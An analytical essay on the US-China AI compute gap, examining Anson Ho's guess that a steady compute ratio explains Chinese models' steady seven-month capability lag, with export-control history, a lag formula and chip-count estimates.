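# The US-China compute gap over time and its relation to the capability gap

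## The claim and the background it needs

The US-China compute gap is the difference between the computing power ("compute") that American and Chinese companies have for developing and running AI systems. Compute comes from specialized chips. American firms such as Nvidia and Google design most of them, and since October 2022 the US government has restricted which ones can be exported to China. The capability gap is the difference between what the two countries' best AI models can do. Analysts usually state it as the number of months since an American model could first do what the best Chinese model can do now.

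The compute gap is large by every available measure. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned more than 70 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI is a research institute that collects data on AI chips, models and companies, and it is the source of much of what outsiders know about the compute gap. Leading figures in Chinese AI described American infrastructure as ten to a hundred times larger at a Beijing conference in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*.

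Despite a compute handicap of that size, Chinese models have neither fallen further behind every year nor caught up. Epoch AI rates models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale fitted statistically to scores on many benchmarks. On that scale, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and through the end of 2025 Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2025, scores 144.6, while OpenAI's o3, released in April of that year, scores 146.8. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cited an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months for a newer pair of models and raised the possibility of nine. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that over the past year commentators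 kept describing China as catching up while evaluations kept showing Chinese models behind.

### Ho's guess

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026), researcher Anson Ho asks whether labs with a tenth of their rivals' compute can compete at the frontier. He concludes that they probably cannot fully make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying them or training on the outputs of stronger models. If so, compute is the main factor in who leads, and a steady capability gap between American and Chinese models suggests a steady compute gap. Ho would "weakly guess that the overall compute gap hasn't changed much over time", and he thinks this is why the capability gap hasn't changed much either.

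The claim is one sentence in a long essay about something else, and Ho hedges it heavily. He can chart only one kind of compute over time, which is training compute, the operations spent on training a particular model. The gap in training compute has grown, though in his view not dramatically, which is mild evidence against the claim.

He also gives reasons not to rely on that chart. A country's best model is often not the one that used the most compute. Ho thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, and Epoch AI's table of models supports him on Grok 4. It lists Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 6.6 × 10²⁵, less than a seventh as much, yet GPT-5 scores 150 on the ECI and Grok 4 scores 147. The table labels both compute figures "speculative". The timing of new methods also affects the comparison. During these years labs were rushing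 to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the switch improved efficiency much more than most innovations do. A lab that switched a few months early would have looked better than its compute alone could explain.

Ho's guess is about overall compute, which includes everything a developer can use for experiments, training and serving users. Its biggest weakness is a lack of data, which Ho acknowledges. Without enough data, the argument could become circular, because someone who already believes that compute drives capability could infer a steady compute gap from the steady capability lag, then use that gap to explain the lag. Avoiding this requires measuring compute independently of the models' scores. Ho also doesn't assume the compute gap will stay steady, since he sees reasons for it to widen in the next few years.

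### What compute does and how to count it

AI developers use compute to try out ideas, to train the models they release, and to run those models for users (inference). In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with 9.6 percent of it going to the final training runs for released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

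Denain and Wu made the same calculation for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu AI), which had to disclose their finances when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. They divided each released model's estimated training operations by the number a chip performs in an hour of real use, then multiplied the resulting hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00. Final runs accounted for 22.6 percent of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. Their share of actual operations is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending, because chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments than during a big run.

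Serving users takes another large part. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between research and development and inference for around a billion users. Combining that with the 9.6 percent, and ignoring that the two figures are for different years, puts final training runs at about a twentieth of all OpenAI's compute. On those numbers, a lab with a tenth as much compute could match OpenAI's final runs only by using half of its total on them, which would leave it far less for working out what to train and for serving customers.

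Chips differ in speed, so the usual unit for counting them is the H100-equivalent (H100e), named for Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI since 2022. Epoch AI takes the peak number of 8-bit operations (low-precision arithmetic that suits AI) that a chip can perform per second, divides it by the H100's figure, and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. For chips that lack 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses 16-bit performance instead. Epoch AI estimates that the world had around 20 million H100e near the end of 2025.

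The unit measures only rated arithmetic speed, which matters for China in particular. Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market, counts as one H100e because it has the same peak speed as the H100, but Denain and Wu note that it has worse memory and slower connections to other chips. Epoch AI warns that the rated speed of Huawei's chips may not reflect their real-world performance either. The unit can also understate capacity for serving users, which depends heavily on memory. Worldwide capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity measured in arithmetic operations grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

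### Four different compute gaps

"Compute gap" can refer to at least four quantities, and they need not move together.

The broadest compute gap is in national chip stock, meaning all the AI chips that a country's companies hold at a given date. The figure of just over 5 percent is based on this stock. It covers the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland Chinese customers bought, but leaves out smuggled ones. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate, from October 2026, based largely on customs records. It finds that 72 percent of the AI compute produced since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. This estimate counts chips by where they are, while the earlier one counts them by who owns them. The newer percentages give a US-to-China ratio of about seven to one and the older ones about 14 to one, but because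 the methods differ, the two ratios don't show a change over time.

Chinese companies also rent chips in data centers outside China through the cloud, which is known as remote access. Ownership counts leave these chips out of the Chinese total, and include them in the American total if an American cloud company owns the data center. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling also excludes them, because it covers only hardware physically moved into China. The compute available to Chinese developers is therefore larger than the Chinese stock, but estimating the difference requires separate evidence.

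The two countries can also be compared by the compute used in single training runs. Estimates exist for many models, but the American figure is often missing. Epoch AI's table marks its estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with published weights, as "confident", but lists training compute as unknown for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both from November 2025. OpenAI's accounts also suggest that a final training run uses only a small share of a lab's compute.

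Budgets of individual labs come closest to what Ho has in mind. He compares Anthropic with MiniMax and Zhipu AI, and says it spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two combined. Lab budgets and national chip stocks can grow at different rates because most AI chips do other work, such as choosing what to show people on social media. OpenAI used roughly 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and a smaller share a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew from about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to about 1.7 million two years later. The whole recorded Chinese stock was just over 5 percent of 20 million H100e, or a little above one million. If the leading American lab takes a growing share of its country's chips and the leading Chinese labs don't, the gap between the labs widens even if the gap between the countries stays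 the same.

### Ratio and difference

For each of these quantities, "the gap is stable" has to mean that the ratio of American to Chinese compute is stable. When both sides are growing fast, the absolute difference grows fast too, even if the ratio stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American developers start with 100,000 H100e and Chinese developers with 10,000. If both then grow tenfold, the ratio stays at 10, but the difference grows from 90,000 to 900,000 H100e.

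| | American H100e | Chinese H100e | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100,000 | 10,000 | 90,000 | 10 |
| Later, if Chinese compute also grows tenfold | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 900,000 | 10 |
| Later, if Chinese compute grows only fivefold | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 950,000 | 20 |

The difference in the second row is ten times that in the first, but the ratio is the same. In the third row the ratio has doubled, but the difference is barely larger than in the second. News of an enormous American data center, or of a shortfall of hundreds of thousands of chips in China, is therefore almost no help in judging whether Ho is right. That requires growth rates for both countries.

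### The export controls

Chinese growth depends partly on which chips the US government lets Nvidia and its competitors sell. The rules come from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Department of Commerce that licenses exports. The main dates are these:

- October 2022: the bureau restricts sales of advanced chips to China, including Nvidia's A100 and H100.
- October 2023: it extends the limits to Nvidia's A800 and H800, and to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.
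- April 2025: it blocks the H20, Nvidia's next chip for China, and reverses course three months later.
- January 2026: it opens the way for case-by-case sales of the more powerful H200.
- November 2026: it restricts chips for data centers abroad that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

Between these dates Nvidia kept redesigning its products. The first rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), led Nvidia to make the A800 and H800, whose slower connections between chips kept them under the limit. DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), which also describes the redesign. In 2023 the bureau dropped connection speed as a test and added a limit on performance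 density, meaning performance relative to chip size (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, 2023). Nvidia then released the H20, which had fewer cores but memory suited to inference.

The rules since then have loosened as well as tightened. Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* dates the H20 ban to April 2025 and the promise of new licenses to three months later. Under the January 2026 rule, the bureau no longer presumes that it will refuse an H200 license, and a separate 25 percent tariff gives the government a cut of the sales, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is the first to cover remote access. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud*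 (2026) describes it as a worldwide license requirement, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that it can apply even to chips already installed abroad, if the data center later starts renting them to Chinese companies on a large scale. After so many policy changes in four years, a constant compute ratio would be slightly surprising.

### The argument as premises

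Spelled out in full, Ho's guess becomes an argument with four premises:

1. The compute ratio between the United States and China has been roughly constant since 2023.
2. A constant compute ratio yields a constant capability lag.
3. The capability lag has been roughly constant.
4. Nothing else explains the constant lag better.

If premises 1 and 2 are true, the lag should be steady, and premise 3 is the observation that it has been. Premise 4 is needed because other causes could also produce a steady lag. For instance, labs that mostly copied the frontier might trail it by a fairly fixed number of months, whatever their share of the chips. If the ratio turned out to have doubled while the lag stayed the same, then either compute matters less than Ho thinks or something else offset the change.

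The claim depends heavily on the word "roughly". The lag has been as short as four months and as long as 14, so it is constant only in a loose sense. The compute estimates are even less precise. For smuggled chips alone, Epoch AI estimates between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e. Whether the argument holds despite this imprecision depends on how many months of lag a given change in the compute ratio corresponds to. Premise 2 concerns that relationship, so it is discussed first.

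## How a compute ratio becomes a lag in months

If American developers have ten times as much compute as Chinese developers, and both grow at the same pace, then Chinese developers have as much compute today as American developers had some time ago. The lag depends on how fast American compute has grown. At 5x a year, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months, so a tenfold gap is a lag of about 17 months. Premise 2 of Ho's argument, that a constant compute ratio yields a constant lag, extends this to better methods.

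### Deriving the lag

Better methods let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms and data. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given capability, a developer who adopts it has twice as much effective compute on the same chips.

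The derivation uses four quantities:

- R is the compute ratio, meaning American compute divided by Chinese compute.
- g is the growth rate of compute, for now the same in both countries. It is a continuous rate, so growth of 5x a year means g = ln 5, or 1.61, where ln is the natural logarithm.
- a is the rate at which methods improve, in the same units. Methods that become 3x as efficient each year mean a = ln 3, or 1.10.
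- s is the number of years that Chinese developers take to adopt a new American method.

On a logarithmic scale, exponential growth is a straight line. If k is the logarithm of American effective compute at the start, then after t years:

ln (American effective compute) = k + g·t + a·t

ln (Chinese effective compute) = k + g·t − ln R + a·(t − s)

Chinese developers have 1/R of the compute, which subtracts ln R. Their methods are s years old, which subtracts a·s. The distance between the two lines is therefore ln R + a·s, and it stays the same over time. The American line rises by g + a each year, so dividing the distance by that speed gives the number of years since American developers were where Chinese developers are now:

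lag = (ln R + a·s) / (g + a)

The result doesn't depend on the shape of the curve relating effective compute to capability, as long as capability always rises with effective compute and both countries are on the same curve. Under these conditions, American developers passed each level of capability on the date they passed the matching level of effective compute.

With R = 10 and compute growing 5x a year, the lag from compute alone is 2.30 / 1.61 = 1.43 years, or 17 months. If methods also improve 3x a year and everyone gets them at once, American effective compute grows 15x a year and takes less time to grow tenfold, so the lag falls to 2.30 / 2.71 = 0.85 years, or 10 months. If the same methods reach China six months late, the lag is 13 months.

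The formula also gives the lag as a weighted average of the 17-month delay from compute, weighted by g, and the six-month delay from copying, weighted by a. When methods improve faster, the lag is closer to the copying delay.

### Published growth rates

The growth rate of training compute is fairly well established. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts it at 5x a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 4x to 6x. Using another rate in that interval changes the 10-month lag estimate by less than a month.

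Ho's guess, however, concerns overall compute, which may grow at a different rate. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) finds the same growth rate for the leading AI supercomputers between 2019 and 2025. The top labs are growing faster than the industry. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute spending is rising 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. Epoch AI also finds that chip performance per dollar improves by about 1.5x a year, so their compute is growing very roughly 6x and 4.5x a year, respectively. A rate of 5x a year therefore looks reasonable for the leading labs, and 2.5x for the industry.

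The rate at which methods improve is much less certain:

- Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates about 1.6x a year from algorithms alone, holding data and model size fixed.
- *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2x to 6x from a 2024 study.
- *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of roughly 3x to 4x, including a guess of 4x by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.
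- Ho's best guess, counting data and everything done after initial training, is 10x, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 50x.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from an AI safety research institute, tracks the cheapest model yet to reach each capability level and arrives at the figure in its title.

These numbers differ partly because they measure different things. The data is also sparse, since few models have both a known training compute and comparable scores. Ho reports an improvement of 30,000x a year for one capability threshold, which he dismisses as an outlier.

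Ho gives a few examples of the copying delay in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release, and several labs followed OpenAI's first reasoning model within months. Even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it. Six months is a plausible middle value for the delay.

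The table shows the lag in months at a compute ratio of ten, for two growth rates of compute and four rates of improvement in methods.

| Methods improve, per year | Compute 5x a year, methods shared at once | Compute 5x a year, methods six months late | Compute 2.5x a year, methods shared at once | Compute 2.5x a year, methods six months late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6x | 13 | 15 | 20 | 22 |
| 3x | 10 | 13 | 14 | 17 |
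| 10x | 7 | 11 | 9 | 13 |
| 60x | 5 | 9 | 6 | 10 |

The same tenfold compute ratio gives a lag of anywhere from five to 22 months, depending on which published growth rates are used. Because rates can be chosen to give the observed average of seven months, a match is weak evidence for Ho's guess. A better test is whether the lag changes with the ratio as the formula predicts.

### When the ratio changes

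Doubling the ratio adds ln 2 / (g + a) years to the lag. If compute grows 5x a year and methods improve 3x a year, a doubling adds three months. It adds two months if methods instead improve 10x a year, and four if compute instead grows only 2.5x. The lags implied by the two national estimates discussed earlier, about seven to one and 14 to one, therefore differ by only about three months.

If the ratio R grows at a continuous rate r, while g remains the growth rate of American compute, ln R rises by r each year and the lag lengthens by r / (g + a) years per year. The lag therefore grows by about three months a year if the ratio doubles annually, and by about one month a year if the ratio grows 25 percent annually.

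Because the lag responds so slowly, it is hard to infer the ratio from it. If the ratio grows 25 percent a year for three years, it nearly doubles, but the lag grows by only three months. The observed lag has varied by much more than that, so this change could easily go unnoticed. A roughly steady lag is good evidence against a tenfold change in the ratio, if the growth rates stayed the same, but poor evidence against a twofold change.

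### When progress speeds up

At a fixed ratio, faster growth in compute shortens the lag. Faster improvement in methods also shortens it, if China can copy a method in less time than the lag from compute alone (17 months in the example). If methods improve 10x a year instead of 3x, the lag in the example falls from 10 months to 7 when both countries get new methods at the same time, and from 13 months to 11 when China gets them six months late.

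Progress has sped up, so a lag of the same number of months now represents a larger capability gap. Epoch AI finds that the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. If the lag stayed at seven months through this change, the gap grew from 3.5 points to about eight.

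Whether a constant ratio can explain that depends on what caused the acceleration. The index appears to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. The scale was not built to produce this relationship, since *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) derived the index from benchmark scores without using data on compute. If the relationship held throughout, effective compute must have started growing more than twice as fast, and a 10-month lag caused by the compute gap should have shrunk to between four and five months. A constant lag would then need another cause, such as a rising ratio or slower copying.

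But with compute growing 5x a year, methods would have to improve more than 100x a year, above even MIRI's figure. Part of the acceleration may instead come from a steeper stretch of the curve relating effective compute to index points. In that case the lag needn't shrink, because the formula doesn't depend on the curve's shape.

A single large jump in efficiency has a different effect from a lasting speed-up. Ho's survey lists an estimate that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on some benchmarks. Suppose American labs make such a jump and Chinese labs copy it four months later, while the compute ratio stays at ten and all other methods are shared immediately. Until Chinese labs copy the jump, the lag stays at 10 months. Once they do, their models surpass everything American models could do before the jump, so they trail by only the four months since it happened.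 Over the next six months, the lag climbs back to 10. The lag can therefore change by several months while the compute ratio stays constant.

### Diminishing returns

Two theoretical papers seem to disagree about what happens to a developer with less compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models how a developer's budget determines performance. The budget buys computing operations at the current price of hardware, and algorithms turn those operations into performance. As hardware and algorithms improve, a given level of performance costs less (the paper's "access effect") and a given budget buys more performance (its "performance effect").

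In an example from Pilz and colleagues, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell by about 3.8x a year, so someone with a tenth of the budget could have afforded the same classifier about 21 months later, but by then the larger investor could afford something better. Pilz and colleagues conclude that capabilities spread while big spenders keep their lead, and that the lead grows if big spenders raise their budgets faster or keep their methods secret. The lead shrinks where performance reaches its maximum.

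Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, conclude that big spenders eventually have little advantage. They compare a frontier developer, whose spending grows about 3.6x a year, with a "meek" developer who spends $1,000 on training forever. Hardware improves 1.4x a year for both, and algorithms 2.8x. They measure performance by loss, which is a model's error in predicting text, and use an existing estimate of how it falls with compute C:

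loss = 1070 · C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The exponent is small, so each reduction in loss takes far more compute than the one before, and no amount of compute brings loss below 1.7. The meek developer's disadvantage in loss grows at first, peaks after about 3.3 years on these numbers, and then shrinks toward zero.

However, the meek developer never catches up when the gap is measured in months. In this scenario the compute ratio grows 3.6x a year, so by the drift formula the lag lengthens by almost six months every year, even as the difference in loss disappears. With a fixed ratio of ten and the growth rates used earlier (5x for compute and 3x for methods), the difference in loss halves about every 20 months while the lag stays at 10 months. Diminishing returns therefore make a lag matter less without changing its length.

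How much the compute gap matters depends on what people want from the models. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a follow-up from the same research group, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove that performance gaps eventually vanish on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, even if one developer's compute grows exponentially faster. The gaps persist on many measures without an upper limit. One such measure is the length of task a model can complete, because halving the error rate at each step roughly doubles the number of steps a model can complete in a row.

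The paper applies this to export controls. Restricting a rival's compute only delays the rival where performance has a ceiling, but it can sustain a gap indefinitely on unbounded measures. Fogelson and colleagues warn that the US-China gap could grow on one measure and shrink on a similar one. Measuring the gap in months avoids part of that problem, since it only requires knowing which model is better. This method fails once both countries' models score near 100 percent and the ranking becomes noise.

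### Where the assumptions are weakest

Compute may not keep growing at the current rate in either country. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, a limit that frontier developers may reach around 2027. Leading labs have also been taking a larger share of the world's chips, and Epoch AI points out that their growth will eventually depend more directly on total chip production. If compute growth in both countries fell from 5x to 2.5x a year, while methods improved 3x a year and were shared at once, the same compute ratio would mean a lag of 14 months instead of 10.

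The formula also assumes that both sides divide their compute in the same way, so that a tenfold advantage in overall compute is a tenfold advantage in training. By Denain and Wu's estimates, final training runs take more than twice as large a share of research and development compute spending at MiniMax as they did at OpenAI. If a Chinese lab puts twice the American share into final runs, an overall ratio of ten becomes a training ratio of five. This takes three months off the lag in the short run but leaves less compute for experiments or customers. The split also varies among American labs. Reported figures that Epoch AI uses for Anthropic in 2025 imply $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for serving users, so research and training took about 60 percent, compared with roughly half at OpenAI.

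The assumption of a shared curve may be the most doubtful. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models using the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the older LSTM. The transformer's efficiency advantage grew with scale. Ho reads their results as a gain of 6.3x at 10¹⁵ operations and 26x at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to 2023 training runs, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 percent of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help more at larger scale.

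If they are right, published estimates of *a* partly count the growth of compute a second time. If everyone already used transformers and nobody invented anything new, efficiency relative to an LSTM would still rise every year because training runs get bigger, but a developer with a tenth of the compute would be the full 17 months behind. The more the measured progress depends on growing compute in this way, the closer the lag should be to 17 months instead of 10. The evidence comes from very small models, though. Ho notes that the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude, and he thinks better data explains much of the progress that the experiments leave out.

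### Compute that buys better methods

Developers use compute to find better methods as well as for larger training runs. This section has so far counted only the larger runs and assumed that methods improve at a rate that doesn't depend on compute. Ideas that work in small models often fail in large ones, so labs have to test them at scale. A lab with ten times the compute can run more of these tests, or bigger ones.

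The effect on the lag depends on whether the additional experiments give the US a fixed lead in methods or a faster rate of improvement. If American methods were always twice as efficient as Chinese ones, a compute ratio of ten would become an effective ratio of 20, and the lag would be three months longer but constant. If instead American methods improved 3x a year and Chinese methods 2x, with no copying, the lag would lengthen by nearly two months every year, even if the compute ratio never changed.

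Copying limits how far the lag can widen, because a developer who can adopt any American method after s years never falls more than s years behind in methods. For the lag to keep widening at a fixed compute ratio, American labs would also have to keep their discoveries secret for longer and longer. Pilz and colleagues saw labs becoming more secretive. For example, OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023.

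AI systems that do research could strengthen the link between compute and methods. Frontier companies can run more copies of better models to speed up their own work, and Ho thinks this could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays fixed. In April 2026 he thought the gains were perhaps noticeable but not decisive. By October, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. This measures usage, and the researchers' methods may be improving much more slowly. If the agents give American labs a lasting speed advantage, the lag in months will grow as it would if the compute ratio were rising.

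## Chips legally sold to China or made there

Premise 1 of Ho's argument is that the compute ratio has been roughly constant since 2023. On the Chinese side of that ratio, the easiest chips to count are those that Chinese companies designed or legally bought. By the end of 2025 these totaled 1.2 to 1.4 million H100e, out of about 20 million worldwide. The Chinese total was growing quickly, but more slowly than the world total.

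### How analysts count chips

Nvidia doesn't regularly disclose how many chips of each model it sells, so analysts estimate the numbers from its revenue. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes how Epoch AI does this. Epoch splits Nvidia's reported quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware among chip models, using the company's comments to investors, and divides each model's revenue by an estimated price. In one quarter in spring 2025, for example, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of the H20, the chip it was then making for China. At about $11,400 each, that is roughly 400,000 chips. An H20 counts as 0.15 H100e, so the quarter's sales were about 60,000 H100e.

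Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped four million chips of the H100's generation (Hopper) and three million of the next one (Blackwell) by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Huang's figures exclude China, so they are a check on the method but not on the estimates for China. The closest thing to a check on those is a Reuters report that analysts put H20 shipments in 2024 at about a million. The revenue method gives 1.1 million, which is 13 percent of Nvidia's $102 billion in compute revenue that fiscal year divided by a price of about $12,200 a chip.

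Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals span a factor of about two for most chips and quarters. Its counts also exceed the number of chips companies can use. Vendors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a server assembler, and installation can take months more. Epoch AI also doesn't subtract chips that have failed or gone out of service.

Epoch AI's imports explorer, the source of the 72 and 10 percent shares given earlier, instead combines customs records with estimates of domestic production. This avoids guessing who bought what from Nvidia.

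### From the A100 to the H20

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, uses Epoch AI's data to total legal purchases by chip. Before the first export controls in October 2022, Chinese companies bought about 198,000 A100s. An A100 has a little under a third of an H100's arithmetic speed, so these equal 62,000 H100e. Epoch AI's Nvidia data begin in 2022, so the count may miss some A100s bought in 2020 or 2021. AMD's equivalent chip, the MI250X, adds fewer than 1,000 H100e.

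Over the following year Nvidia sold China about 121,000 A800s (38,000 H100e) and 116,000 H800s (116,000 H100e). Both chips kept the originals' arithmetic speed, so China, which accounted for 19 percent of Nvidia's data center sales in this period, received a similar share of the computing power Nvidia sold.

Nvidia sold the H20 to China from February 2024 to April 2025. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of them, almost 13 times as many as they had bought H800s, but these provided only about twice as much computing power (224,000 H100e). An H20 cost about $12,000 in 2024 and an H800 about $30,000, but the H20 was so much less powerful that its price per H100e was about $80,000, nearly three times the H800's. China still provided about 13 percent of Nvidia's compute revenue but received only about 5 percent of the computing power Nvidia sold, measured in H100e. AMD's MI308X, also made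 for China, added 22,000 H100e, although You and colleagues are unsure whether AMD shipped it in large numbers.

ChinaTalk estimates that China has legally bought just over 460,000 H100e from abroad, with a 90 percent interval of 395,000 to 570,000. This excludes the newly licensed H200, since few have arrived. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites Reuters reports that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained roughly 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 more were being held in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't approved large-scale imports. An H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so the Hong Kong stockpile has more computing power than all of China's earlier legal purchases combined. If Beijing approves those imports, the record below will need a large revision.

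### Huawei and the other Chinese chipmakers

Huawei's AI chips are the Ascend 910B and the newer 910C, which has two processors in one package. Epoch AI has no revenue figures for these chips, so it relies on outside analysts, whose estimates differ. Estimates of 910B shipments in 2024 range from 200,000, in the Financial Times, to 450,000, from the research firms SemiAnalysis and Bernstein. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 chips of both kinds and Bernstein projected 700,000, but the US Commerce Department gave a figure of only 200,000. Epoch AI suspects that the department counted only chips made entirely in China.

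Much of Huawei's chip output has contained foreign-made components. Epoch AI reports that a teardown of the Ascend 910C found processors from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had obtained the processors through a shell company and stockpiled the memory before US controls on it took effect. The Ascend counts are therefore a poor measure of how many chips China could make with its own factories and materials.

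You et al. estimate 450,000 Ascends in 2024 and 800,000 in 2025. Converting these to H100e involves more guesswork, because published ratings of the 910B's 16-bit speed range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second and Huawei hasn't published an 8-bit rating for the 910C. They assume that its 8-bit speed is twice its 16-bit speed, as is usual for AI chips. They estimate 180,000 H100e in 2024 (90 percent interval 130,000 to 240,000) and 530,000 in 2025 (450,000 to 620,000).

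Epoch AI doesn't track China's smaller chipmakers, but ChinaTalk does. The largest is Alibaba's T-Head, which has sold about 470,000 chips. At 0.15 H100e each, these total 70,500 H100e. Cambricon follows with 44,000 H100e, Hygon with 27,000 and Baidu's Kunlunxin with 26,000. Five others, led by Enflame, add about 37,000, although the counts for at least three of them stop in mid-2025. The nine companies total about 204,000 H100e, less than a third of Huawei's total. Including Huawei, ChinaTalk estimates domestic production at 904,000 H100e, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million.

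### The record year by year

The table lists these counts in chronological order, in H100e. It assumes that a million of the H20s and all the MI308Xs arrived in 2024 and the rest of the H20s in 2025. It leaves out the smaller chipmakers, whose sales are hard to date.

| Period | Bought from Nvidia and AMD | Made by Huawei | Total | World | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to October 2022 | 63,000 | no estimate | 63,000 | – | – |
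| October 2022 to October 2023 | 155,000 | no estimate | 155,000 | – | – |
| 2024 | 171,000 | 180,000 | 351,000 | 4.9 million | 7% |
| 2025 | 74,000 | 530,000 | 604,000 | 12.3 million | 5% |
| 2026 (forecast) | tens of thousands so far | 880,000 | about 900,000 | over 23 million | under 4% |

The world figures for 2024 and 2025 are rough estimates, based on the assumptions that the world's stock grew 2.6-fold in 2025, as it did in the year to mid-2026, and that sales grew 2.5-fold between 2024 and 2025, in line with Epoch AI's trend. The 2026 row uses Epoch AI's forecasts for Huawei and for Nvidia alone, so the true world total will be higher.

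Chinese companies added more computing power every year, and its source changed almost completely. Between 2024 and 2025, their purchases from Nvidia and AMD fell by more than half while Huawei's output tripled. Huawei's growth kept the Chinese total rising by about 70 percent, compared with 150 percent for world sales.

### Why the datasets disagree

The published estimates of China's share range from just over 5 percent to 15 percent.

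| Dataset | What it counts | Date | American share | Chinese share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chip owners | Chips by owner, from five large designers | End of 2025 | over 70% (five companies) | just over 5% | about 14 |
| Epoch AI, chip imports | Chips by location, including Chinese-made ones | 2022 to June 2026 | 72% | about 10% | about 7 |
| Pilz and colleagues | Known AI supercomputers by location | Early 2025 | 75% | 15% | 5 |

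The ownership estimate covers the same chips as the year-by-year table. The table's Chinese total through 2025 is 1.17 million H100e, or 6 percent of 20 million, which fits "just over 5 percent" given the rounding. Epoch AI mostly infers a chip's owner from its type. It assigns nearly all H800s, H20s and Ascends to China because their makers aimed them at that market. The decline it finds in China's share is probably more reliable than the percentage itself, since an error that affects every year equally doesn't change the trend.

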